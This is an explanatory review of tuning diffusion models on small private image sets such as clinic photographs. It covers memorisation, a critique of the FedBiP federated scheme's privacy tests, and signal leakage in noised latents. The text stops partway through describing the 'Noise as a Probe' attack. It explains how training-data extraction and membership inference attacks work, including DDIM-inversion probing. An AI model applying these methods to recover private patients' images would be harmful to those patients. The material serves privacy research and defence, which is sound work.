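# Tuning diffusion models on private client images: matching local data, memorisation and leakage

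## How a diffusion model is tuned to private images, and what counts as a leak

Diffusion models are image generators that turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. Companies and research groups train them on very large public collections, and anyone who has the resulting weights can adapt them to a much smaller collection. Suppose a dermatology clinic has 300 photographs of skin lesions that it cannot publish because they are part of patients' records. A hospital elsewhere is building a melanoma classifier and would like images that match the clinic's camera, lighting, and mix of skin tones and diagnoses. The clinic could tune a public generator to its photographs and share synthetic images, the tuned generator, or a smaller set of numbers that makes another party's generator produce such images.

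Whether this protects the patients depends on how much information from the original photographs remains in what the clinic sends. A synthetic image may be a near-copy of a photograph of one patient's shoulder, and a file of model weights may let an outsider work out whose photographs were in the collection. The clinic is an example of a client, meaning any party that holds private images and adapts a generator to them.

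### From photograph to noise and back

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the diffusion process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, mainly to save computation. An encoder network turns the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z(0), and a decoder network turns a latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the open model that grew out of this work, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per location, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. This reduces a 512 × 512 colour photograph from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. The compression loses a little detail but doesn't hide the image, because anyone with the public decoder can turn the latent back into a recognisable picture.

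Noise comes next. The formula goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to pixels. For a latent it reads:

z(t) = √ᾱ_t · z(0) + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, t is a step number from 1 to T, and ᾱ_t is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. In the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ_t is about 0.90 at step 100, 0.08 at step 500 and 0.00004 at the last step. For data scaled to unit variance, the signal-to-noise ratio is ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t), the power of the remaining image divided by the power of the added noise. It is about 9 at step 100 and below 0.1 at step 500.

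The denoiser is the network that predicts the noise in a noisy latent. One training step picks an image and its caption c, draws a random t and a random ε, mixes them by the formula, and asks the denoiser for ε. The training loss is the average squared error of the answer:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z(t), t, c)‖²

The symbol θ stands for the denoiser's weights, which each step nudges so as to lower the error. (For years the denoiser was almost always a U-Net, a convolutional network. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a shift to transformers, which makes no difference to the argument about copying below.)

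To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards through the noising steps. At each step, it estimates the clean latent from the predicted noise by rearranging the noising formula. *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) gives the next latent as a weighted mix of the current one and this estimate, plus a little fresh noise. The weight is nearly all on the current latent at first and entirely on the estimate at the last step. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

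Text enters through a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and through cross-attention layers in the denoiser, where each location of the latent takes in a mix of those vectors weighted by relevance. On its own this tends to steer too weakly. The usual fix comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They dropped the caption at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it, and combined the two predictions when sampling:

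ε̃ = (1+w) · ε_θ(z(t), t, c) − w · ε_θ(z(t), t)

A larger w pushes the image further towards the caption and away from what the model would generate without one, but reduces variety. The later Stable Diffusion v1 versions were trained with 10% of captions dropped, and the example code from CompVis uses a guidance scale of 7.5, which corresponds to w = 6.5.

### Ways to personalise the generator

Personalisation means adapting a pretrained generator to a small set of images. In DreamBooth fine-tuning, the heaviest method, the client continues training with the ordinary loss on its own pictures and updates most of the denoiser's weights. The captions attach an invented marker to a familiar category, such as "a [V] dog" in *DreamBooth* (2022) or perhaps "a [V] skin lesion" for the clinic. Without a safeguard, this damages the category itself, and the tuned model draws the client's dog even for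 the plain prompt "a dog". To prevent this, *DreamBooth* adds a prior preservation loss, which also trains the model on ordinary pictures of the category that the original model generated. *DreamBooth* uses three to five images per subject, though two were sometimes enough for a common subject such as a corgi, presumably because the pretrained weights already encode most of what a corgi looks like.

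LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains small added matrices. To a layer's d × k weight matrix W₀, it adds the product BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. *GenDDS* (2024), a paper on generating driving videos, stresses that r is much smaller than d or k. For a 1,280 × 1,280 weight matrix and r = 4, the client trains 10,240 numbers, while the 1.6 million in W₀ stay fixed.

Training a concept vector leaves the model itself unchanged. The client adds one new "word" to the text encoder's vocabulary and uses the training loss to adjust only that word's embedding, until prompts containing it produce pictures like the client's. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, note that this method has trouble reproducing fine detail, which makes it less useful for dermatology but may help protect patients' privacy.

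An image-conditioning adapter lets a picture serve as the prompt. An image encoder such as CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions) summarises a reference picture as a vector, or embedding, and a few added layers feed it into the denoiser. Uni-ControlNet, one of the systems surveyed in *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), accepts CLIP image embeddings in this way. If somebody has already trained the adapter on public data, the clinic only needs to compute embeddings of its photographs, with no further training.

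Some methods store far more numbers than others. The denoiser sizes below come from *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a larger successor to Stable Diffusion.

| Method | What the client trains | Numbers stored for the client |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth fine-tuning | Most of the denoiser | Up to 860 million (Stable Diffusion 1.x) or 2.6 billion (SDXL) |
| LoRA | Added matrices | About 1 million, for 100 matrices of the size above at r = 4 |
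| Concept vector | One text embedding | 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.x |
| Image-conditioning adapter | Nothing, if the adapter is public | One embedding per image, often 768 or 1,024 |

For comparison, the latents of the clinic's 300 photographs come to 4.9 million numbers. A fully tuned denoiser has about 175 times as many weights, the LoRA file holds a fifth as many numbers, and a concept vector holds a twentieth as many as the latent of one photograph. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much of the photographs each could store. Most of what the denoiser's 860 million weights encode was there before the clinic tuned them, and a short vector can still single out one photograph if the generator can already draw something very close to it.

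### What leaves the building

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners. Usually, a server sends out the current model, each client computes an update on its own images and returns it, and the server combines the updates. This round repeats, often hundreds of times. In one-shot federated learning, each client uploads only once and doesn't send raw images. A pretrained generator on the server suits this setting because each client needs to send only enough information to steer it. The server can then generate a synthetic dataset that resembles every client's images and train the shared classifier on it.

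The clinic's photographs never move, but something computed from them does. Depending on the system, it may be:

- synthetic images that the client generated itself
- tuned weights, either the whole denoiser or just the LoRA matrices
- gradients, meaning the direction and amount by which the client's images would shift the weights of a shared model
- latents of the client's images with noise mixed in
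- concept vectors
- averages of image embeddings or of other features

A noised latent comes from one photograph, and only the noise protects it. Averaging 300 photographs blends them, but averaging three, as might happen with a rare diagnosis, blends them much less. Gradients fall in between, depending on how many images the client pooled before computing them.

An outsider's ability to extract private information also depends on access. Wei and colleagues distinguish among black-box attackers, who see only finished images, grey-box attackers, who also get the denoiser's intermediate outputs at each step, and white-box attackers, who have the weights. Posting a tuned model online gives everyone white-box access. Sharing a fixed batch of synthetic images reveals less than the black-box setting usually assumes, because outsiders cannot request more. In the federated case, the server is also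 a possible attacker, and it receives the upload first.

### Why a few hundred images invite copying

Suppose training went perfectly, so that the denoiser reached the lowest possible loss on a finite set of latents x₁, …, x_n. Under squared error the best prediction is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is. Given a noisy latent z(t), the only possibilities are the n training latents, so the ideal estimate of the clean latent is

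ẑ(0) = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z(t) − √ᾱ_t · xᵢ‖² / 2(1−ᾱ_t))

and the weights add up to 1. It is a weighted average of the training images, in which the images nearest to the noisy latent count most. Nothing in it refers to the plausible lesions that the clinic happened not to photograph.

An example with two training images shows the consequence. Let each "image" be a single number, −1 or +1, and let the sampler's current value be 0.5. When the noise is heavy, with ᾱ_t = 0.01, the weights are 52.5% on +1 and 47.5% on −1, and the estimate is 0.05. At ᾱ_t = 0.5 the weights are about 80% and 20%, and the estimate is 0.61. At ᾱ_t = 0.99 the odds in favour of +1 are e to the power 99.5, so the estimate is almost exactly +1. The last sampling step puts all its weight on the estimate, so the sampler outputs +1. Other starting noise leads to −1. The sampler never finishes at a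 value between the two, such as 0 or 0.5, and adding a third training image at 0.2 only adds a third possible output. The same thing happens with 300 lesion images in 16,384 dimensions, where the early estimates are composites of many lesions and the final one is a training photograph.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, start from this fact, which holds unless the number of images grows exponentially with their dimension. No real dataset is that large, yet well-trained generators mostly produce new images. To find out why, they trained small U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale 32 × 32 images of celebrity faces and checked 10,000 generated faces at various points in training. They counted a face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

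Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies of training images began to appear later, after roughly 300 steps per image in the dataset. With 10,000 images, that would be about 3 million steps, leaving a wide window in which the model generates good faces without copying any. The delay grew in proportion to the dataset even when every step used all the images, so it can't be explained by the network seeing each picture more often in a small set. The proposed explanation is that networks fit smooth functions first. The ideal denoiser for a finite dataset has a smooth part, close to what an unlimited supply of faces would give, and a jagged part specific to the training images. In a simplified network that can be solved exactly, the smooth part takes a fixed time to learn, while the jagged part takes a time proportional to the number of images.

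With the clinic's 300 images, copying would start around step 90,000, slightly before the pictures are any good. Only above about 330 images is there a window in which training can stop with good pictures and no copying. That threshold can't be assumed to hold for Stable Diffusion. The networks tested had at most 16 million weights and were trained from scratch, whereas a tuned generator makes good pictures from the outset, and the common Adam optimiser reaches both good pictures and copying in far fewer steps. The proportionality seems more likely to transfer. If it does, copying starts after a tenth as many steps on 300 images as on 3,000, so a recipe that is safe for the larger set may not be safe for the smaller one. *Beyond Memorization* (Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, 2025) argues that stopping early only postpones memorisation. That is true if training later resumes, but a client who stops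 within the window and doesn't resume avoids it.

An MIT experiment published in August 2026 produced a compatible result by a different method. *When AI art has no author* (MIT, 2026) describes how Zheng Dai and David Gifford built generators out of many small components, each trained on a different slice of the data. To see what a generator would have produced without a given picture, they switched off the components trained on it. They did this for every picture and measured how far the most different result was from the original output. Across 24 generators, trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images, that distance shrank as an inverse power of the dataset's size. It also shrank as the dataset grew when they held the removed fraction of the data constant, and when they checked the method at small scale by training 1,282 separate models.

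The finding is reassuring for large datasets, but that applies more to the public pretraining data than to a client's own images. The clinic has a small dataset, where each image matters most. Dai says the ensembles do very poorly with little data, so the small-dataset results also come from the models that least resemble a generator anyone would use. The experiment also measures only influence on outputs, so it doesn't show what an attacker could extract from the weights.

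### Measuring a leak

Memorisation is a model's ability to produce a near-copy of a particular training image. Most work on tuned generators measures how close two images are with SSCD similarity, a score from a copy-detection network. Two images that score 0.7 or above are commonly treated as copies. Wu and colleagues use 0.7 as a strict threshold and 0.6 as a loose one. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, perhaps more so for close-ups of skin, where photographs of two different patients can look alike.

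In an extraction attack, someone who does not have the training images recovers them from the model. Success is usually measured as the share of training images for which at least one recovered image passes the threshold. In 2023 researchers extracted about a hundred images from Stable Diffusion by generating hundreds of pictures for each of many captions and keeping those that repeatedly came out nearly the same. Most of the extracted images had many duplicates in the training data, a weakness that CompVis acknowledge in their model card. Images are much easier to extract from tuned models. Wu and colleagues recovered about 20% of the tuning images in most cases.

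In membership inference, the attacker already has an image and wants only to determine whether it was used in training. If a clinic's tuning set contains only melanomas, showing that someone's photograph was in it reveals their diagnosis, even if no picture gets out. Researchers often summarise such attacks by AUROC, the probability that the attack scores a random training image above a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. But a low AUROC can hide an attack that reliably identifies some of the images. For example, an attack that always recognises 10% of the clinic's training photographs and guesses on the rest has an AUROC of only 0.55. Its true-positive rate at 1% false positives, the share of training images it identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones, is about 11%. With 300 training and 300 unused photographs, that is about 33 correct identifications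 and 3 wrong ones.

Some leaks fit neither definition. Wei and colleagues list extraction, membership inference, the reconstruction of images from gradients, and property inference, which is an attempt to learn facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a given condition. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz point out that a model can also reproduce a recognisable person in a scene that no training image shows. They also calculate the effect of repeated sampling. Suppose one patient accounts for 2% of the training data, and the probability of any event under the model is within 1 percentage point of its probability in the data. Each output then has at least a 1% chance of showing that patient, and the chance that at least one of 500 outputs does so is above 99%. The 1-point limit is hard to verify for high-dimensional images, so the calculation is better read as a warning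 about unlimited sampling than as an estimate.

Differential privacy approaches the matter from the other side, by bounding what any attack could achieve. A randomised procedure M, which might be the entire tuning run, satisfies it if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the noise ε above, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The bound applies directly to membership inference. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, no attack can have a true-positive rate above 2.7% at 1% false positives. At ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the bound rules out almost nothing, although actual attacks may still do badly. The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If the clinic counts each photograph separately, a patient with six photographs gets considerably weaker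 protection than the stated ε suggests.

Clients normally obtain the guarantee by adding random noise to what they compute from the images. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz warn that a meaningful privacy budget often requires enough noise in training to degrade the model badly. Small datasets make this worse because the noise has to be large enough to hide any one image, and a set of 300 has few other images to help hide it.

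## FedBiP: synthesising images that match each client's data

*FedBiP* (Federated Bi-Level Personalization; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also relies on random noise, but it adds the noise to the latents of the client's images and has no privacy budget. It is designed for one-shot federated learning among clients that have few images each and whose images look different from client to client. Each client uploads noised latents and a few concept vectors. The server feeds these to an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, whose weights never change, to generate synthetic images that resemble the client's. It then trains a classifier on the synthetic images.

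### Where prompts alone fall short

In a simpler scheme, the clients would send only their category names, and the server would turn those into prompts. Chen and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion v1.4 on two kinds of image that are rare in its training data. One was airplane doodles, drawn in a few plain lines, from the quickdraw part of DomainNet, a benchmark that shows the same everyday objects in six styles, or domains. The other was dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, from DermaMNIST, a collection of close-up images showing seven types of skin lesion.

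They generated 100 images of each, with prompts such as "A quickdraw style of an airplane", and compared them with real ones using the internal features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On a two-dimensional map of those features, the synthetic images were far from the real ones. The model tends to draw quickdraw objects in much finer detail than a doodle has. Its lesions looked like dermatoscope pictures of a generic skin lesion, without the features that distinguish a dermatofibroma.

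The lesion images are the worse failure for a classifier. If a synthetic "dermatofibroma" could equally be any of the other six types, its label is almost meaningless, and training on it may harm the classifier. Someone who judged the images only on realism might not notice the problem.

### What the client computes and uploads

FedBiP personalises the starting noise and the prompt, the two inputs to a text-to-image generator that a client can change without changing the generator's weights.

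The starting noise comes from the client's own photographs. Suppose the dermatology clinic is processing a photograph of a melanoma. It encodes the photograph as a latent z_i(0), picks another of its melanomas at random, and encodes that one as z_j(0). It draws a mixing weight γ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. Then it blends the two latents and applies the noising formula at the last step, T, where the noise is heaviest:

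z_i(T) = √ᾱ_T · [γ · z_i(0) + (1−γ) · z_j(0)] + √(1−ᾱ_T) · ε

The clinic does this for every photograph and stores each result with its diagnosis. About 95% of the weights fall between 0.3 and 0.7, so most of the latents are blends, although at 0.7 one photograph has more than twice the weight of the other. Blending works less well for rare conditions. If the clinic has only two photographs of a diagnosis, every blend mixes the same pair. If it has only one, there is nothing to mix it with, and the published algorithm doesn't cover this case.

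None of this requires training, but the prompt does. The client takes a template such as "A [S] style of a [V]" and learns vectors to fill the two slots. S represents the general look of the client's images, and each category has its own V. Both start as random numbers, and the client adjusts them together to lower the usual noise-prediction loss, keeping the generator frozen and using the filled-in template as the caption.

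On DomainNet, S and each V replace one token apiece, so each is 768 numbers long. On DermaMNIST, S takes two tokens and the V for each diagnosis takes four, perhaps because the generator has more to learn about lesions than about everyday objects such as airplanes. FedBiP trains these vectors on the original images rather than the blends, so blending partly protects the starting latents but not the concept vectors.

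The client then uploads the noised latents, their labels and the vectors, and does nothing further. In the main experiments, a DomainNet client holds 160 images. Their latents, one per image, contain 2.6 million numbers in total, while the vectors add only 8,448, so nearly the whole upload consists of noised versions of individual images.

Learning the vectors takes the most computing power, because the client has to run the denoiser forwards and backwards on its own hardware. The original experiments used a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, a requirement that a hospital could meet but most phones could not.

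### What the server does with it

For each latent, the server fills the template with that client's vectors, removes the noise step by step, decodes the result and attaches the label. Before generating each image, it adds a little random noise to S to make the images more varied. It adds this noise after the upload, so the noise doesn't protect the client from the server. The server can start generating one client's images while other clients are still working. Once it has images for every client, it trains the classifier on the combined set. The classifier is a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

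Chen and colleagues tested three versions. FedBiP-S generates twice as many images as the client holds, FedBiP-M five times as many and FedBiP-L ten times as many. The larger versions require no extra training by the client, but the client has to upload more latents. FedBiP-L presumably sends about ten noised latents per photograph, each with its own partner, mixing weight and noise. A server operator trying to learn about a photograph would then have about ten latents to work from.

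### Accuracy on everyday objects

The DomainNet experiment had six clients. Each client had images from a single domain, with 16 in each of 10 categories. The experiment mainly compared FedBiP with federated averaging and pooling. In federated averaging, the clients train copies of the classifier on their real images and the server averages the weights, here over 50 rounds. Pooling means training the classifier directly on all the clients' real images in one place, which they could do if privacy were no concern. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final classifier labelled correctly, averaged over three runs.

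| Client's images | Federated averaging | FedBiP-S | FedBiP-L | Pooled real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 73.12 | 68.07 | 77.52 | 73.63 |
| Infographics | 59.85 | 54.06 | 60.94 | 61.76 |
| Paintings | 63.77 | 58.24 | 65.20 | 69.18 |
| Quickdraw | 16.26 | 51.09 | 51.85 | 72.83 |
| Real photographs | 87.90 | 80.44 | 83.16 | 87.86 |
| Sketches | 68.07 | 57.17 | 68.24 | 75.28 |
| Average | 61.49 | 61.51 | 67.82 | 73.42 |

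On average, FedBiP-L closes about half of the gap between federated averaging and pooling, and it uses one upload instead of 50 rounds. It also beats the other one-shot systems in the comparison, including one that sends image captions (61.69%) and one that sends learned category descriptions (62.52%).

Almost all of the gain over federated averaging comes from quickdraw, though. Without that domain, FedBiP-L averages 71.0% and federated averaging 70.5%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. FedBiP-L therefore mainly helps the one client whose images look unlike the others', with little change on average for the other five. Federated averaging probably fails on quickdraw's doodles because the one set of weights fitted to them has little influence when averaged with five sets fitted to richer images. The doodles aren't hard to classify in themselves, since a classifier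 trained on the pooled images gets 72.83% of them right.

The number of synthetic images strongly affects accuracy in every domain except quickdraw. FedBiP-S reaches 51.09% there, and using five times as many images adds less than a point. In the other five domains, FedBiP-S averages 63.6%, about seven points below federated averaging, and FedBiP reaches that level only with the full tenfold set. Chen and colleagues also tried sets of up to 20 times the original size and chose 10 as the best trade-off between accuracy and generation time.

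Accuracy on real photographs falls from 87.90% to 83.16%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the pretraining data, since Stable Diffusion already generates photographs well and tying it to 160 of them makes its output less varied. PACS, a similar benchmark with four domains, shows the same pattern more strongly. FedBiP-L raises accuracy on sketches from 31.25% to 51.70% but lowers it on photographs from 86.31% to 74.85%. A client with ordinary photographs might therefore reasonably prefer not to take part. FedBiP-L averages 62.67% on PACS, against 59.63% for federated averaging and 67.32% for pooling. The gaps are much smaller on OfficeHome, which has household and office objects and no domain as unusual as quickdraw. There, FedBiP-L averages 61.52%, federated averaging 60.00% and pooling 64.38%.

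On clipart, FedBiP-L does better than the pooled real images, so pooling is a useful reference point but not an upper limit. Pooling gives the classifier only 960 images from all six clients, while FedBiP-L gives it 9,600 synthetic images that also draw on what Stable Diffusion learned about clipart from the web.

FedBiP also benefits from having more clients. Chen and colleagues split each domain among up to five clients, for a total of up to 30, each still with 16 images per category. Federated averaging performed about the same as before, and FedBiP's lead grew to 9.51 percentage points.

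A later test casts some doubt on these figures. In *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning*, Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared FedBiP with their own system. Using the same number of synthetic images as FedBiP-S, they measured 51.19% for FedBiP on DomainNet and 17.77% on quickdraw.

### Accuracy on skin lesions

DermaMNIST is closer to the clinic's situation. Chen and colleagues divided it among five clients, which represent research institutions. All the images come from the same dataset, so no client has a distinct style like quickdraw's. The clients differ in their mix of diagnoses, which the researchers controlled with a parameter β. At β = 0.5 the mixes are moderately uneven, and at β = 0.01 nearly all of a client's images may come from one or two diagnoses.

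| Mix of diagnoses | Federated averaging | FedBiP-S | FedBiP-L | Pooled real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every client | 53.47 | 53.84 | 56.10 | 60.08 |
| Moderately uneven | 51.98 | 51.47 | 55.03 | 60.08 |
| Very uneven | 43.99 | 45.32 | 48.15 | 60.08 |

FedBiP-L gains 2.6 to 4.2 points over federated averaging, with the largest gain where the clients differ most. These gains are small compared with the quickdraw result, but they aren't due to a single unusual client. Gains on a satellite dataset with 21 types of land use are similar, at 1.5 to 2.4 points. The caption-based system reaches only 40.82% on the lesions, which supports the concern that its generator can't depict a dermatofibroma accurately.

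FedBiP still falls eight points between the first row and the last. This is a little puzzling, since the server trains on all the clients' synthetic images together, however the originals were divided. Perhaps some clients in the last row have too few images of a diagnosis to learn a good vector for it, but Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop.

These accuracies are also low in absolute terms. Even when trained on all the real images in one place, the classifier gets two in five lesions wrong. The experiment is evidence that the synthetic images carry useful information about lesions, but it provides little evidence on whether a clinic could use the resulting classifier.

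### Which part does the work

Chen and colleagues then switched on FedBiP's components separately, on the three benchmarks of everyday objects.

| Personalised inputs | DomainNet | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only prompts with style and category names | 60.22 | 58.90 | 53.23 |
| Category vectors | 61.71 | 59.15 | 55.81 |
| Style vector | 63.96 | 60.08 | 56.32 |
| Starting latents made from the client's images | 66.08 | 61.83 | 59.35 |
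| All three, without the noise added to S | 67.09 | 62.78 | 60.84 |
| All three, with the noise added to S | 67.82 | 62.67 | 61.52 |

Category vectors add little on DomainNet and PACS, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Stable Diffusion can already generate dogs and clocks. The style vector adds more, since prompting with the word "quickdraw" produces the wrong kind of drawing. These findings may not hold for medical images. The clinic's generator can reproduce the general look of a dermatoscope picture but not the differences between diagnoses, so category vectors might matter most there, but the ablation doesn't include DermaMNIST.

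The starting latents contribute the most to the improvement on all three benchmarks. On DomainNet they account for 5.9 points of the full system's 7.6-point gain over plain prompts, and they require no training. Their contribution also matters for privacy, because a starting latent that kept no trace of the photographs should work no better than the random noise the sampler normally starts from.

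The component that improves accuracy most is thus also the one derived from individual images. Uploading only the style and category vectors, which summarise many images at once, would send far less data but reduce accuracy. The table allows only a rough estimate of the reduction because it has no row for the two kinds of vector together.

### What the privacy tests can show

Chen and colleagues say in the abstract that FedBiP matches the client's data "without compromising the privacy regulations". They don't analyse any particular regulation. They support the claim with experiments, most of which examine the system's final output.

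The simplest check is a visual comparison. Chen and colleagues placed synthetic images beside the two real images behind each one and found differences in background, colour, shape, position and pose. They also varied the mixing weight γ from 0 to 1. Even at 0 and 1, where the latent comes from a single image, the synthetic image looked different from the original. They attribute this to the sampling process and recommend weights near 0.5 as the most protective.

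A synthetic image could also resemble a third photograph in the collection. To check, Chen and colleagues used ResNet-18 features to retrieve the three real images most similar to a synthetic one, and again found visible differences. This check is sensible, but ResNet-18 is a classifier, and its features are better at grouping images of the same kind of object than at recognising a copy. A copy-detection score such as SSCD similarity would have been a stronger test.

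Both comparisons use selected examples, which could miss near-copies if they are rare. If 1% of the synthetic images were near-copies, a random selection of 20 would contain none about 82% of the time. Searching all the synthetic images and counting those above a similarity threshold would have shown how often copying occurs. Even at a rate of 1%, the 3,000 images that FedBiP-L makes from the clinic's 300 photographs would include 30 near-copies.

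Comparing finished images also cannot show that the upload is safe. The server holds the noised latents themselves and could try to recover the photographs by any method, not just with FedBiP's prompts and sampler.

Only one of the tests examines the latents directly. Chen and colleagues plotted a histogram of the values in a blended latent before and after adding noise. The values afterwards looked much more like a standard normal distribution, so they concluded that the noised latent contains less information about the images and is safer to send. They are right that adding noise removes information, but a histogram shows only how often each value occurs, not where. If 16,384 random draws from a normal distribution were arranged so that the large values formed the outline of a lesion, the lesion would be clearly visible, but the histogram would still be a bell curve.

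FedBiP also mentions a safer variant, in which the client would average all its latents in the category instead of blending two, but leaves it for future work.

### The membership test

The only privacy test with numerical results is a membership inference test on the final classifier. A classifier usually does better on images it has trained on than on new ones, so an unusually low loss on an image suggests that it was in the training set. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the classifier's average loss on the clients' images and its average loss on images no client had used. They did the same for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. A smaller gap makes it harder for an attacker to infer which images were used in training.

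| Dataset | Loss gap, federated averaging | Loss gap, FedBiP | Entropy gap, federated averaging | Entropy gap, FedBiP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 0.598 | 0.161 | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| PACS | 0.446 | 0.124 | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.586 | 0.413 | 0.090 | 0.055 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so a difference in loss converts to a ratio of probabilities. On DomainNet under federated averaging, the correct label typically gets about 1.8 times as much probability on a client's own image as on an unused one. Under FedBiP the ratio is about 1.2. On DermaMNIST, FedBiP lowers the ratio only from 1.8 to 1.5.

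Some reduction is unsurprising, because FedBiP's classifier isn't trained on real client images and so can't memorise them directly. It is more surprising that so much of the gap remains on DermaMNIST, where the classifier still does noticeably better on the clients' real lesions than on other lesions. Something specific to those images must have passed through the upload and the generator into the synthetic training set. Membership would also matter most for this dataset.

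A difference between averages is a weak measure because it can hide a large advantage on a few images. Chen and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

The more basic limitation is that the test measures only what an outsider could learn from the finished classifier. The server, or anyone who intercepts the upload, has a noised latent for every image and vectors fitted to the unblended originals. The upload could therefore reveal a great deal even if the classifier revealed nothing. The comparison with federated averaging has the same limitation, since it covers the model after the 50 rounds but not the 50 sets of weights each client sent along the way, so it can't show which system exposes a client more to the server.

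### No formal guarantee

In the doctoral thesis *Addressing Data Heterogeneity, Scarcity, and Training Efficiency in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, lead author Haokun Chen (2025) writes that FedBiP avoids sending client-specific image data, because clients send low-dimensional latents "further anonymized" by interpolation and heavy noise. The claim about image data is generous, since anyone with the public decoder can turn a noise-free latent back into an image. The protection has to come from the interpolation and the noise.

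FedBiP adds Gaussian noise but has no differential privacy guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a limit on how much one photograph can change what the client releases, and enough noise to mask a change of that size. FedBiP sets no such limit, and takes its noise level from Stable Diffusion's schedule, whose designers chose it for image quality. The client releases the concept vectors without noise. *Navigating Heterogeneity and Privacy in One-Shot Federated Learning with Diffusion Models* (Mendieta, Sun and Chen, 2025) evaluates another system, FedDiff, under differential privacy and adds a filtering step to improve the quality of the images it generates in that setting.

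## How much of an image survives in the noise a client uploads

The schedule that FedBiP takes from Stable Diffusion stops short of pure noise. At the last step, where FedBiP makes its uploads, the noising formula becomes

z(T) = 0.068265 · z(0) + 0.997667 · ε

The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.00468, so the noise has about 214 times the power of the image. The noise almost completely hides the image in any one of a latent's 16,384 numbers, but each number keeps a faint trace of it, and someone who knows what to look for can add up those traces.

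### Why the last step isn't pure noise

*Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traced a defect of Stable Diffusion to this leftover signal. Up to version 2.1, the model produced pictures of medium brightness even for the prompt "Solid black color". During training, the noisiest latents still contain the average of each channel of the real image, and the denoiser learns to rely on it. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is always close to zero, so the picture comes out at medium brightness.

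Lin and colleagues rescaled the schedule so that no signal remains at the last step, adjusted the training target and sampler to suit, and tuned Stable Diffusion for another 50,000 steps, after which it could draw solid black. The denoiser had evidently been using the faint signal that the original schedule left. Other schedules leave less. The one from Ho and colleagues scales the image by 0.0064 at the last step instead of 0.068, so less than a hundredth as much of the image's power survives.

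Broad features survive best because most of the power in real images is in gradual changes across the picture, while the noise is spread evenly over coarse and fine detail. In *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023) noised an image to the last step of Stable Diffusion's schedule and partly recovered its mean colour and rough layout by keeping only the noisy image's lowest spatial frequencies.

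For example, suppose one channel of a latent has an average of 0.5 over its 64 × 64 locations. After noising, the image contributes 0.034 to that average. Averaging 4,096 independent noise values shrinks the noise by a factor of 64, to about 0.016. The image's contribution to the average is therefore about twice the size of the noise, although it is far smaller than the noise at any single location.

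### Testing membership through the starting noise

*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a membership inference attack on tuned models that uses the image signal left in the noise. If tuning teaches the denoiser to connect faint traces in the noise with particular training images, then sampling from noise that contains those traces should reproduce those images. This should work less well for images the model never trained on.

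The attacker chooses the prompt and the starting noise, and sees only the finished image. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker also has a copy of the public model that the owner tuned. Diffusers, a widely used software library, accepts custom starting noise, but the attack would fail on a website that takes only text prompts.

To plant the traces, Lian and colleagues use DDIM inversion. DDIM is a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, so the same starting noise and prompt always lead to the same image. Inversion runs it backwards. It begins with the clean latent of the image in question, has the denoiser predict the noise in it, and uses the prediction to compute an estimate ẑ(0) of the clean latent. Then it mixes the estimate and the predicted noise at the next, slightly higher noise level:

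z(t) = √ᾱ_t · ẑ(0) + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z(t−1), t−1, c)

The attack uses the usual noising formula with predicted noise in place of random noise, and covers the whole schedule in 100 jumps. The result looks like noise, but a sampler that starts from it tends to produce something like the original image.

Lian and colleagues first tried inverting images with the tuned model. On MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, the average distance between a training image and the generated one fell from 0.40 with random noise to 0.25 with inverted noise. For images not used in training, it rose from 0.50 to 0.54.

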